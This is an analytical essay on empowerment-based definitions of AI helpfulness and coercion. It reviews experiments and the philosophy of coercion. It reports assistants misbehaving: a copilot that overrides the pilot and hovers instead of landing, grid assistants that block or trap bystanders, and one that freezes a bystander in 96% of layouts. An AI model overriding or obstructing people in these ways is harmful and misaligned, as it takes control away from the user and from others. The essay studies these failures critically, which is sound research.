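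Sampling thousands of trajectories was too slow for experiments with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a proxy. Their program simulates a few sequences of random actions from the current state and measures the variance of the final positions. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. If someone can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line, and both are equally likely, the variance is 25. If they can reach every whole number from 0 to 10, all equally likely, the variance falls to 10, although the number of options has risen from 2 to 11. The proxy also doesn't distinguish random disturbance from control, and Du and colleagues say it relies on the noise being low and the same everywhere. On the grid, it still worked nearly as often as the direct estimate, but it took more steps.

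They tested the proxy on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program receives the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the flags, and can override the player. They trained two versions of the copilot. Both earned reward for landing at the goal, and one also earned the variance bonus, with c set to 0.001. Twenty participants played 50 rounds with each version without knowing how the two differed.

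Average landing rates rose from 17% without the bonus to 33% with it, a highly significant difference. Participants also agreed more strongly with the bonus that the copilot's actions made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). Their average agreement that they had sufficient control over the lander was higher too (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions (p = 0.175). A study of only 20 people could easily miss a real gain in perceived control. However, participants' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier but left them less control of the left and right thrusters.

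So the bonus helped people land, but it is less clear that it did so by giving them more control. Results with simulated pilots add to this doubt. One that never touched the controls landed 5.9% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 9.7% with the bonus. A pilot that does nothing has an effective empowerment of zero in both cases, so the extra landings must have come from the copilot flying better. For a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the rate rose from 8.5% to 30.7%. Better control may well explain part of that gain, but the landing rate alone can't distinguish it from better flying by the copilot.

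When Du and colleagues raised the weight c too far, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and it could prevent landing altogether. The likely reason is that a craft in stable flight can still go in many directions, while one that has landed has almost nowhere to go. Suppose hovering earns a bonus of b at every step, and landing earns L once and nothing afterwards. With γ as the discount factor, hovering indefinitely is worth c · b / (1 − γ). The copilot does better by hovering once

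c > L(1 − γ) / b

With L at 100, b at 1 and γ at 0.99, that happens when c exceeds 1. This leaves out the game's penalty for running out of time, which discounting makes small if the time limit is far off. The person wants to land, which uses up their options, but the bonus rewards the copilot for preserving those options.

This failure is partly due to the proxy, which measures how freely the lander could move regardless of who is steering. A copilot can therefore score well while ignoring the pilot. Calculating the pilot's actual empowerment would penalise that copilot, but it would barely penalise one that obeyed every command except the one to land. If the pilot can reach 64 positions, including the landing site, blocking that site lowers empowerment only from 6 bits to 5.98. A pilot kept in the air also has more options afterwards than one who has landed, so adding up empowerment over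 the whole flight could make the obstruction count as help.

### Foraging, tag and cooking

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their choice measures only on simulated agents. They trained a leader to pursue its own goal, froze its behaviour, and then trained a helper to increase the leader's choice. The grids with doors and apples, where the helper sometimes shut the leader out of a dead end, were the simplest of their three environments.

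In the foraging environment, two agents can pick up an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The leader's immediate choice, measured as the entropy of its next action, averaged 55.3% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19.1% with a partner that moved at random. Its normalised reward was 94.3% with the cooperative partner and 4.0% with the random one. A new helper trained to maximise the leader's immediate choice did about as well as a helper trained on the leader's own reward, and far better than one that acted at random or sought out varied states.

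In the tag environment, a team of chasers pursues the leader, and three helpers can get in the chasers' way. A leader that was doing well had an average immediate choice of 56.7%, compared with 26.9% for one that was doing badly. The chasers caught the leader less often when the helpers maximised its choice than when the helpers were absent, acted randomly, or even shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think maximising choice worked better than sharing the reward because a helper that shares the reward learns only when the leader gets caught, whereas choice gives feedback at every step.

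These results support the claim better than the lander results do, because in the foraging game the measured choice rose during training along with the leader's reward. But the measure wasn't completely independent of the leader's goal. Immediate choice depends on the leader's policy, which came from training it to collect apples. Choice is low when the leader is waiting beside an apple for its partner, because it has only one sensible move, and high when it is near several apples, because it has several good moves. The same positions would have had different scores if the leader had been trained to collect something else. The helper's reward therefore carries information about the leader's goal, even though the helper never learns what that goal is.

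Effective empowerment has the same property, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents it as an advantage because the assistant helps the person reach the states they tend to seek instead of all possible states. Myers and colleagues' assistant learns in a loop, acting alongside the simulated person and recording what happens. It uses contrastive learning to estimate the person's effective empowerment from these records, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by reward, to increase that estimate.

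On the grid with two blocks, this method eventually did about as well as the 2020 one, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant moving at random. Myers and colleagues then moved to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play prepared the dishes while the assistant moved ingredients and plates around. The average rewards were:

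| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in every kitchen, and it beat an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward. However, the random assistant did surprisingly well. In the cramped room, the random assistant earned 69.26, effective empowerment earned about a third more than that, and the variance proxy earned only 5.13. An assistant that maximises a bad estimate of someone's empowerment can therefore be much worse than one that isn't trying to help at all. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that raising true empowerment helps, since true empowerment may have fallen in that kitchen, but it is a reason not to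 assume that an assistant raises empowerment just because it was programmed to.

Myers and colleagues also describe a behaviour that shows how the empowerment objective differs from cooking well. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waits for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds one to the same pot, although another pot is nearly full. Following the person's lead makes the person's action matter more, but it may not be the quickest way to serve soup.

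### Assistants that write code

In Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the approach reaches language models. Their assistant suggests code as a programmer types. Assistants of this kind often start well and then run on into something the programmer didn't want, so the authors set out to train one that stops in time. Their training method takes a program, cuts it off at a random point, and finds the longest continuation that a language model considers predictable enough:

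choose the largest i such that −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and η is a threshold. With η at 4, the value in the study with human participants, the continuation must have a probability above 1 in 16. The assistant learns to write as much as the threshold allows and then stop.

Predictability is connected to empowerment because the information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If the next token is nearly certain, typing it gives the programmer hardly any influence over how the program turns out, so they lose little by letting the assistant type it. They then get sooner to a point where they have a real decision to make. This argument is sensible, but the method computes only predictability, which gives an approximate upper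 limit on the influence the programmer gives up. It doesn't measure how much influence they gain later.

When a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, the assistants raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. 61% said the trained assistant made more relevant suggestions, but this difference was not significant.

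The trained assistant also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person against the untrained assistant's 333. Multiplying these figures by the acceptance rates gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person for the trained assistant and 21 for the untrained one. People apparently preferred the assistant that contributed less often. This fits the paper's view that the trained assistant leaves decisions to the programmer, but it fits equally well with people disliking interruptions.

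Preference is weak evidence of empowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' view of reality, giving them value judgments that weren't really their own, or leading them to act against their values. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. The study's idea of disempowerment is much broader than a loss of bits, so it doesn't refute the coding result, but it shows that in ordinary use people can approve of conversations that may disempower them.

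Task success has a similar problem. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support people's agency, includes requests from students who want guidance but not the answer. An assistant scores well if it explains the background and leaves the student to finish. The benchmark links this to empowerment because someone who learns can do more later. An assistant that completes all of a student's predictable code might help them solve more problems today but leave them less able to write code next month.

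### Help as promoting someone's actual goals

The main rival to the empowerment account is simpler: to help someone is to promote what they are actually trying to achieve. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, used this idea to model how people, including young infants, recognise that one agent is helping another up a hill or getting in its way. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes their model world, a maze in which a robot is strong enough to push a piece of cheese around. The cheese has a goal of its own, and the robot may get a "social reward" that depends on the reward the cheese receives. An observer who sees only the movements works backwards using Bayes' rule:

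P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) · P(goal)

An explanation is more probable if it makes the observed action likely and was plausible to begin with. A push to the left is good evidence that the robot wants to help if the cheese is heading left, but suggests that the robot wants to hinder if the cheese is heading right. Ullman and colleagues report behavioural evidence for the model. The empowerment-change test would classify both pushes the same way if they left the cheese with the same options.

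Their model defines helping by the helper's intention, while the test looks at the effect of the influence. These can differ, as when the goal-inference assistant tried to help but left a block on the true goal. To compare the two accounts directly, we can restate the goal-based one in terms of effects, so that influence helps a person with goal g if it makes them more likely to attain g than they would have been in the reference case.

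Assistance games build the goal-based account into the design of an assistant. The person and the assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn about it while acting. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of these games, with empowerment standing in for the unknown reward. On that reading, the goal-based and empowerment accounts are compatible, because help means promoting the person's goals and empowerment is a useful substitute when the assistant can't tell what those goals are. Heitzig and Potham are less confident that assistants will be able to tell, because people's goals change and the same behaviour can fit different goals.

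The two accounts agree exactly in a simple case. Suppose a building has N rooms, the person is equally likely to want any of them, and k are open. Their chance of being able to reach the room they want is k/N, and their empowerment is log₂ k, so opening more rooms raises both. Whatever the person wants, if the assistant opens a room and changes nothing else, their empowerment rises and they are no worse off, though they are better off only if they want the new room.

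*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a more general result of this kind. Let 𝓔 be effective empowerment summed over time, J the average reward a person obtains across all the goals they might have, and β a measure of how reliably they choose better actions. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is the usual mathematical constant. This puts a floor under J, and more empowerment means a higher floor. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states and that every state is reachable. Even then, a higher floor doesn't imply a higher reward. If the floor rises from 1 to 2, the average reward can still fall from 5 to 3. And J is an average over possible goals, so a particular person can do worse while the average improves.

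When some outcomes matter more to a person than others, their empowerment can rise while they become less able to get what they want. Suppose someone wants the kitchen 91% of the time and each of three other rooms 3% of the time, and all four are open. An assistant then locks the kitchen and opens two storerooms the person never wants to enter. Empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32 bits, but the chance that the person can reach the room they want falls from 100% to 9%.

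Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap can be as large as one likes. In their example a person has four possible goals, and an assistant chooses between two interfaces. One responds to commands that lead to the goals. The other blocks those commands and gives the person seven switches that affect nothing they care about. Over three steps, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the useful interface they can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Replacing the useful interface with the switches is therefore a gain of 5.3 bits, although the person goes from being able to attain every goal to being able to attain none. (If only the final state counts, the figures are 6 bits and 2.32, so the order is the same.)

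A defender of the test could fairly reply that useless switches shouldn't count as outcomes. But someone would then have to decide which outcomes are useful, and that depends on the person's goals, which the test was supposed to avoid using.

The accounts also sometimes disagree when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, in groups of 50, each with eight actions that lead by chance to five outcomes. They ranked the situations in each group by empowerment, measured as channel capacity, and by a quantity that increases with the person's average chance of attaining a goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means complete agreement, so the two rankings put about one pair of situations in five in opposite orders. In this setting, moving a person from one random situation to another with higher empowerment would make them less able to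 attain their goals about a fifth of the time.

The accounts also differ on commitments. Myers and colleagues point out that when a family decides to have a child, it has fewer places it can go on holiday. An assistant devoted to the family's empowerment might therefore hinder the decision. On the goal-based account, an assistant that prepares the family for the child is helping, even if the family ends up with fewer options.

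## Does coercion always lower empowerment, and is every loss coercion?

Experiments with simulated bystanders help show whether every loss of empowerment is coercion, and simple arithmetic is enough to check whether coercion always lowers it.

### Bystanders in a crowded grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of small simulated worlds, to find out how often an assistant that serves one person takes control away from another. Each world is a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point for reaching it, then get a new goal elsewhere. Neither can walk through a box. The assistant learns by trial and error to serve the user, and the bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training.

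They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. The least capable assistant has a body and can only push boxes next to it. The next can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box on the grid, and the most capable can also freeze the bystander for three steps. In each layout they compared an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and acts on it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant acting at random.

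| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any shortfall counts as a loss, so an assistant that made no real difference to the bystander would show a loss in roughly half the layouts, just from noise in the estimates. The 96% is far too high to be noise, but most of the other figures are not far from half. Where the rate was 27% or 31%, the bystander had at least as much control as with the random assistant in about 70% of layouts. The layouts also affect the rates, because the program that generates them puts boxes right next to the user and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore tends to start with something to gain and the bystander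 with something to lose.

Comparing the two columns is more informative because the layouts are the same. The difference between the objectives was highly significant for the assistants without bodies but not significant for those with bodies. Whether a bystander loses control therefore depends on the assistant's objective as well as on how cramped the grid is.

Yang and colleagues then watched the assistants in the layouts with the largest losses. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. An assistant that could also pull boxes rearranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user headed that way, although this didn't happen consistently across training runs. The assistant that left a bystander trapped in a corner had nothing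 to gain from freeing it, because the user's goal never appears in that corner.

The most capable assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The assistant that maximises empowerment has less reason to do this, because the program that scores the user's empowerment already models the bystander as moving at random. This is a plausible explanation for the gap between 96% and 27%, but Yang and colleagues did not test it separately.

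They also prove a general result about when such losses occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and costs the bystander at least δ bits. Let η be how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would, with later occasions counting for less. If everything else the assistant does gives the bystander back at most ε bits, the bystander loses empowerment overall whenever

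ηδ > ε

For example, if five extra trade-offs each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.4 bits, the total loss is 2 bits, which outweighs any other gains below 2 bits. This is little more than arithmetic, but it is useful because it doesn't depend on what the assistant wants the bystander to do, so an assistant can meet the condition while being completely indifferent to the bystander.

One remedy is to have the assistant empower both people. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts, in which a person must pick up a key before a goal counts. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's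 reward but significantly lowered the user's. The two people had equal weight, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for the right weights. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

The rule that every loss is coercion also creates a problem when an assistant helps more than one person. In one layout, the joint assistant left the user with less empowerment than the assistant that served only the user, but with more than a random assistant would have left them. If the reference case is the assistant that serves only the user, the rule counts sharing help with somebody else as coercing the user.

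### Side effects, omissions and competition

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes coercion as a way of controlling a person's actions, and most of the losses in the grid involve no attempt at control. When the assistant stands in a gap that the bystander needs, it isn't trying to make the bystander do anything, so the loss is a side effect. Leaving the trapped bystander in the corner is an omission.

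People also lose options through fair competition. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. If everybody can book the rooms on the same terms, whoever books the last one leaves their colleagues with fewer options without coercing them. The colleagues may still have good reason to complain if the assistant books far more rooms than the manager needs, but their complaint would be about greed or unfairness rather than coercion.

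Freezing is the hardest case to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, most recent philosophers follow Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay limits coercion to proposals, such as threats, that work through the victim's own choice. A frozen bystander makes no choice, so on this view the assistant uses force but does not coerce. Other philosophers count force as coercion too, partly because the two often go together. A prison, for instance, holds people with both locked doors and penalties for trying to escape. On this broader view, an assistant that freezes the bystander to stop it moving near the user seems to coerce it. Some of the losses behind the 96% may therefore be coercion, depending on which definition is right and whether Yang and colleagues have correctly explained why the assistant freezes the bystander.

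The "pure negative" conception of freedom that Carter (2007) defends in *Social Power and Negative Freedom* better describes what a loss of empowerment resembles. On this conception, a person is unfree to do something if other people have made it impossible, whether or not they meant to. If the Australian government fenced off the outback, a man in Milan would become unfree to go there, even if he never planned to. But Australia would not have exercised power over him, because his staying out would no longer depend on his will. Carter contrasts this with two ways of removing someone from a room. Pushing them out is violence. Holding a gun to their head so that they walk out is an exercise of power, and it works only because they could have stayed.

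The fence would reduce the man's empowerment if the horizon were long enough for him to reach Australia. The gun is a clearer case of coercion than the fence, but it leaves the person physically able to take either option.

### A robbery in bits

Suppose a robber threatens to shoot someone unless they hand over their wallet. Before the threat, the person could give the wallet away and be poor, or keep it and be rich. After the threat, they can hand it over and be poor, or keep it and be dead. Two actions lead to two distinct outcomes both before and after the threat, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit each time.

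The robbery shows up if we look one step further. Suppose that being poor leads on to 4 further states, being rich to 8, and being dead to only 1, and that all of these are distinct. Two-step empowerment is then

before the threat: log₂ (4 + 8) = log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits

after the threat: log₂ (4 + 1) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits

This is a fall of about 1.26 bits, so the test correctly classifies the robbery as coercion. However, the fall is entirely because dead people have few options. If someone had accidentally spilled poison on the wallet that would kill anyone who kept it, the owner's empowerment would fall by the same 1.26 bits without a robber.

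Empowerment also doesn't fall if the gun is a toy. The robber can't carry out the threat, so the victim could keep the wallet and still end up rich, and two-step empowerment stays at 3.58 bits. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, uses bluffs to separate coercion from unfreedom, because a successful bluff coerces someone into not acting even though they were free to act. The victim believes they have fewer options, but empowerment depends on what their actions would actually do.

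Even a sincere threat can leave empowerment unchanged. Suppose a committee member can vote for or against a building project, and a blackmailer will publish some old love letters unless she votes in favour. Publication would humiliate her, but she could still do as many things as before. If each vote leads to 8 further states, her empowerment is 1 bit at one step and log₂ 16 = 4 bits at two, with or without the threat. The figures match at every horizon as long as publishing the letters leaves her as many continuations as keeping them private.

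Real blackmail often threatens a person's job or friendships, and losing either would reduce their options, so the test would detect many cases if its horizon were long enough. But the number of continuations can also go up. If publication would let the committee member do two additional things, such as sue the blackmailer or sell her memoirs, her two-step empowerment would rise to log₂ 18, about 4.17 bits, and the test would count the blackmail as help.

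Adding up empowerment over the whole episode would include the effects of giving in, but it would not reliably identify coercion. Someone who pays a blackmailer is poorer afterwards and can do less, but so is someone who gives the same amount to charity. And if the blackmailer only wants a vote, which leaves the committee member with 8 further states either way, giving in does not reduce her empowerment at all.

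Effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does, gives odd results in these cases. People almost never give their wallets to strangers, but at gunpoint they almost always do. Both choices are predictable, so one-step effective empowerment is close to zero with or without the robber. If the victim were brave enough to refuse half the time, the robbery would raise it from about zero to 1 bit and would count as help. If a committee member had been undecided between the two votes, a threat that made her vote predictable would lower her effective empowerment from 1 bit to almost zero, but so would a large enough bribe.

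### Do threats remove options?

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether a threat makes its victim less free. Thomas Hobbes thought that fear and liberty are compatible, since a person who obeys the law out of fear could have disobeyed. Hillel Steiner defends a modern version of this view. He argues that neither threats nor offers reduce anyone's liberty, because they change which option a person prefers but leave the options in place.

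Carter illustrates the argument with a parking space. An offer of $10,000 for not parking there will normally keep more drivers away than a $10 fine for parking there. If the fine removes a driver's freedom to park because it makes parking less attractive than the alternative, the offer must remove it too, and more effectively. Most people who think of freedom as the absence of obstacles would not accept that a generous offer makes someone less free, so they should not say that the fine removes the freedom to park either.

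A threat that doesn't lower empowerment can still harm and coerce. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, distinguishes being free to do something from doing it freely. Someone who gives a mugger their wallet was free to hand it over, since nothing stopped them, but did not do so freely. Prevention concerns what a person is able to do, while coercion concerns an action they actually perform. Empowerment also concerns only what a person is able to do, so it can miss coercion, which depends on why they acted.

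A well-known reply to Steiner, which Garnett attributes to J. P. Day, Carter and Matthew Kramer, is that we should count combinations of options as well as single ones. Someone may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but not free to do both if the two are far apart. Similarly, the mugger's victim can still keep the wallet, but can no longer keep it and then do any of the many things that a stabbing would prevent. The threat physically prevents these combinations, even though it leaves each single option open. Carter can therefore accept Steiner's point about single options and still hold that threats reduce a person's freedom overall.

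The two-step calculation for the robbery is consistent with this reply, because the 8 states that used to follow from keeping the wallet are gone. In the blackmail, however, the total stays the same because one combination replaces another. The committee member can no longer vote against the project and keep her letters private, but she can now vote against it and have the letters in the newspaper. The reply may well be right that threats remove something, but the empowerment-change test requires the stronger claim that they lower the total.

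Garnett accepts that the reply covers the central cases, but argues that it can't fully account for coercion. He thinks one person can coercively control another without preventing them from doing anything. The toy gun seems to be such a case, since the robber would not have stopped the victim from keeping the wallet and walking away unharmed.

### Worse than what?

Nozick's definition doesn't mention the number of options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, person A coerces person B if A aims to keep B from doing something, credibly tells B that doing it will have a consequence that makes it less desirable than not doing it, and B then holds back partly to avoid that consequence. If the committee member votes in favour because of the letters, the blackmail meets all of these conditions.

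Honest business can have the same structure as robbery. A travel agent tells customers they will get a holiday only if they pay, which attaches an unwelcome consequence to keeping their money, just as the robber does. Many philosophers tell the two apart by comparing what happens if the person refuses with a baseline. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber's proposal makes refusal worse than the baseline and is a threat. The travel agent's proposal is only an offer, because people don't normally receive free holidays and refusing leaves them no worse off than the baseline. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but it could also describe a drug company's offer to sell a life-saving medicine.

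This baseline plays the same role as the reference case in the empowerment-change test, and choosing it raises the same problem. Nozick describes a slave owner who beats an enslaved man regularly. One day the owner proposes to spare him that day's beating if and only if he does a certain task. If the man does the task to escape the beating, he has clearly acted under a threat. Yet the proposal looks like an offer, because it makes him no worse off than what he can expect on a normal day.

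Suppose the man can reach 8 further states if nobody beats him, but only 2 after a beating. Before the proposal, the slave owner beats him whether or not he does the task, so he has log₂ (2 + 2) = 2 bits of two-step empowerment. After the proposal, doing the task leads to 8 states and refusing leads to 2, which gives him log₂ (8 + 2) ≈ 3.32 bits. His empowerment is 1.32 bits higher than it would otherwise have been, so the proposal counts as help under the test. If the baseline is instead a world in which nobody beats him, where he would have log₂ (8 + 8) = 4 bits, his empowerment has fallen by 0.68 bits.

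Nozick's solution was to ask the person on the receiving end. Where the expected course of events differs from the morally required one, he uses whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, and the enslaved man would obviously prefer not to face beatings. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on the subject, relies on morality more directly. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it meets two conditions:

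1. The proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than they ought to be if they refuse, which often means violating their rights.
2. The recipient has no reasonable alternative to giving in.

The second condition rules out trivial threats. Wertheimer thinks it also requires moral judgment, because what counts as reasonable depends on what the proposer demands. The threat of a beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet it might not excuse them for murder.

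A moral baseline gives the right answer about the slave owner, but an assistant can't find that baseline by simulating what would happen if the influencer were absent, inactive or acting at random. Someone has to decide what the person is entitled to. The baseline also fails to show that the committee member is being coerced. She is presumably entitled to vote as she likes without anyone publishing her letters, and in that situation she has 4 bits of two-step empowerment, the same as under the threat.

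The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts like Wertheimer's also have trouble explaining how coercion can ever be justified, because they tie it closely to wrongdoing. Yet people commonly think law enforcement is coercive and at least sometimes justified. If a driver deserves a fine for speeding, a state that threatens to impose one isn't threatening to make the driver worse off than they ought to be, so by the first condition it isn't coercing the driver.

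Another approach is to look at which options the person could reasonably accept. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, adopt Allen Wood's view that coercion limits a person's acceptable choices to one. They add that coercion, unlike manipulation, leaves the victim's ability to make decisions intact.

This suggests counting only acceptable outcomes. If the committee member would have found either vote acceptable, the blackmail reduces her acceptable outcomes from two to one, a fall from 1 bit to zero. A bribe would leave both outcomes acceptable, since she could turn it down and be no worse off than before. So counting acceptable outcomes distinguishes threats from offers in this case, which effective empowerment could not do.

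Counting acceptable outcomes works less well for the robbery. Most people would hardly find it acceptable to give a stranger their wallet for no reason, so the victim arguably had one acceptable option before the threat, keeping the wallet, and has one after it, handing the wallet over. The threat changed which option is acceptable but left the number the same. The poisoned wallet also leaves its owner with a single acceptable option, although nobody has coerced them. The count therefore helps only if we also ask who took the other options away, and why.

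### Adding the person's values and the influencer's rights

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, combine several of these ideas in a formal account of how AI systems can benefit or wrong people. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. In their notation, Q is the set of ways of living open to a person. Q resembles a set of reachable options, but they add a valuation v, which scores each way of living against each of the person's own goals. The scores stay separate because people may not be willing to trade one goal against another on a single scale.

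One way of living beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. London and Heidari write M(Q, v) for the ways of living in Q that nothing else in Q beats, which are the ones the person might have reason to choose. They then propose a condition that any morally permissible interaction has to meet. If Q′ is the set of ways of living that are open afterwards,

for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b)

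For each of the best lives available before the interaction, there must be one available afterwards that is at least as good for every goal. A separate condition protects basic rights. If a person could live above a minimum level in areas such as health, bodily integrity and control over their environment, the interaction must leave them at least one way to do so.

The blackmail fails the condition about best lives. Suppose the committee member has two relevant goals, voting according to her conscience and keeping her private life private, and her conscience tells her to vote against the project. Her scores can be written as a pair, with conscience first. Before the threat, voting against scored (1, 1) and voting in favour scored (0, 1), so voting against was best. After the threat, voting against scores (1, 0) and voting in favour still scores (0, 1). Neither is as good as (1, 1) on both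 goals, so the condition fails, even though she has two options throughout. The number of options that no other option beats has risen from one to two, because she now has to choose between her conscience and her privacy.

London and Heidari's definition of coercion requires more than a worse set of options. The influencer must use force, or threaten to make the person worse off, to get the person to choose from a restricted set. The person must regard the new situation as worse in some respect, and the influencer must have no independent right to impose it. Their main example is ransomware, software that an attacker uses, without any right to do so, to lock people out of their own files until they pay. An electricity company that cuts off a customer for not paying the bill also takes away options to get money, and the customer may lose more options than the ransomware victim does. But the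 company normally has a right to stop supplying electricity, so the cutoff normally isn't coercion under this definition.

The requirement about rights also separates coercion from fair competition, which the condition about best lives does not do by itself. If two people apply for the same job, the one who gets it may deprive the other of the career they most wanted. Read literally, the condition about best lives would make it impermissible to take the job. But the winner has a right to apply and is not trying to get the loser to choose anything, so this is not coercion under London and Heidari's definition.

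They are less clear about cases where the influencer has a right. Their definition makes the lack of a right part of coercion, but a footnote says that officials in a just prison coerce inmates without doing wrong, because the officials have a prior right to impose the restrictions. In the footnote, the lack of a right makes coercion wrong but isn't needed for influence to count as coercion. This seems closer to ordinary usage, and it avoids the problem that law enforcement poses for Wertheimer. It also means that whether influence is coercion and whether it is wrong are separate questions, and that a fall in empowerment doesn't answer either.

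### What remains of the test

An assistant using this account would have to know what the person values, what the influencer is trying to get them to do, and what each of them has a right to. It could then recognise the blackmail without calculating empowerment, but it would lose the test's main advantage, which is that it works without knowing the person's goals. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to turn their framework into an automatic check, and they expect that doing so would raise serious ethical and technical problems.

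Measuring losses is still useful for finding cases that deserve a closer look. In Disempower-Grid, the 96% was a sign that something was going badly wrong for bystanders when the assistant could freeze them. Yang and colleagues then had to watch individual runs to find out that the assistant was freezing bystanders that came near the user. They could not have told from the figure alone whether it was doing this or repeatedly getting in the way.

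One part of London and Heidari's account can also be applied without knowing the person's values. If every outcome that was available before remains available, their condition about best lives holds whatever the person cares about, because each of the old best lives is still available. An assistant could therefore check whether any particular outcome has disappeared, rather than whether the total has fallen. If its description of the world includes who has read the letters, this check flags the blackmail, because the victim can no longer vote against the project and keep the letters private. But it also flags the colleague who books the last meeting room, and it misses the robber with the toy gun.

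## When does restricting someone's options help them?

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors onto the rocks. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The ropes take away nearly all his options, but he asked for them and they save his life. If the empowerment-change test classifies this as coercion, the test is wrong. Its defenders can reply that a good restriction lowers empowerment temporarily and raises it in the long run.

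That reply fits some helpful restrictions better than others. People limit their own future choices to avoid temptation, block access to irreversible dangers, shorten menus that lead to mistakes, and require a delay before a drastic act.

### Ropes on request

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding, which he described as making one decision now to become more likely to carry out another later. Suppose Ulysses could sail on to eight places beyond the island or be wrecked, which makes nine possible outcomes. If he is free to steer, he has log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of empowerment over a horizon long enough to reach all nine. If he is tied up, he has zero bits until the crew unties him, after which he can reach the eight places and has 3 bits. Extending the horizon past the untying therefore shrinks the loss from 3.17 bits to 0.17, but the ropes still reduce his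 empowerment.

The same is true of any restriction that only removes actions. With fewer actions there are fewer ways of choosing between them, so capacity can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise at any horizon. (It can rise if the restriction also changes how the world responds. A railing on a windy cliff path takes away the option of stepping off, but it also stops the wind from deciding where the walker ends up.)

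The ropes look bad on this measure because capacity doesn't depend on what Ulysses would actually do, which is steer for the rocks. To get the right answer, we have to compare his empowerment later, in the outcomes with and without the ropes. Once the ship has passed the island, he has 3 bits if he was tied up, and is dead if he was free to steer. "Long-run empowerment" therefore has to mean the empowerment a person goes on to have, added up over time, and calculating it requires predicting their behaviour.

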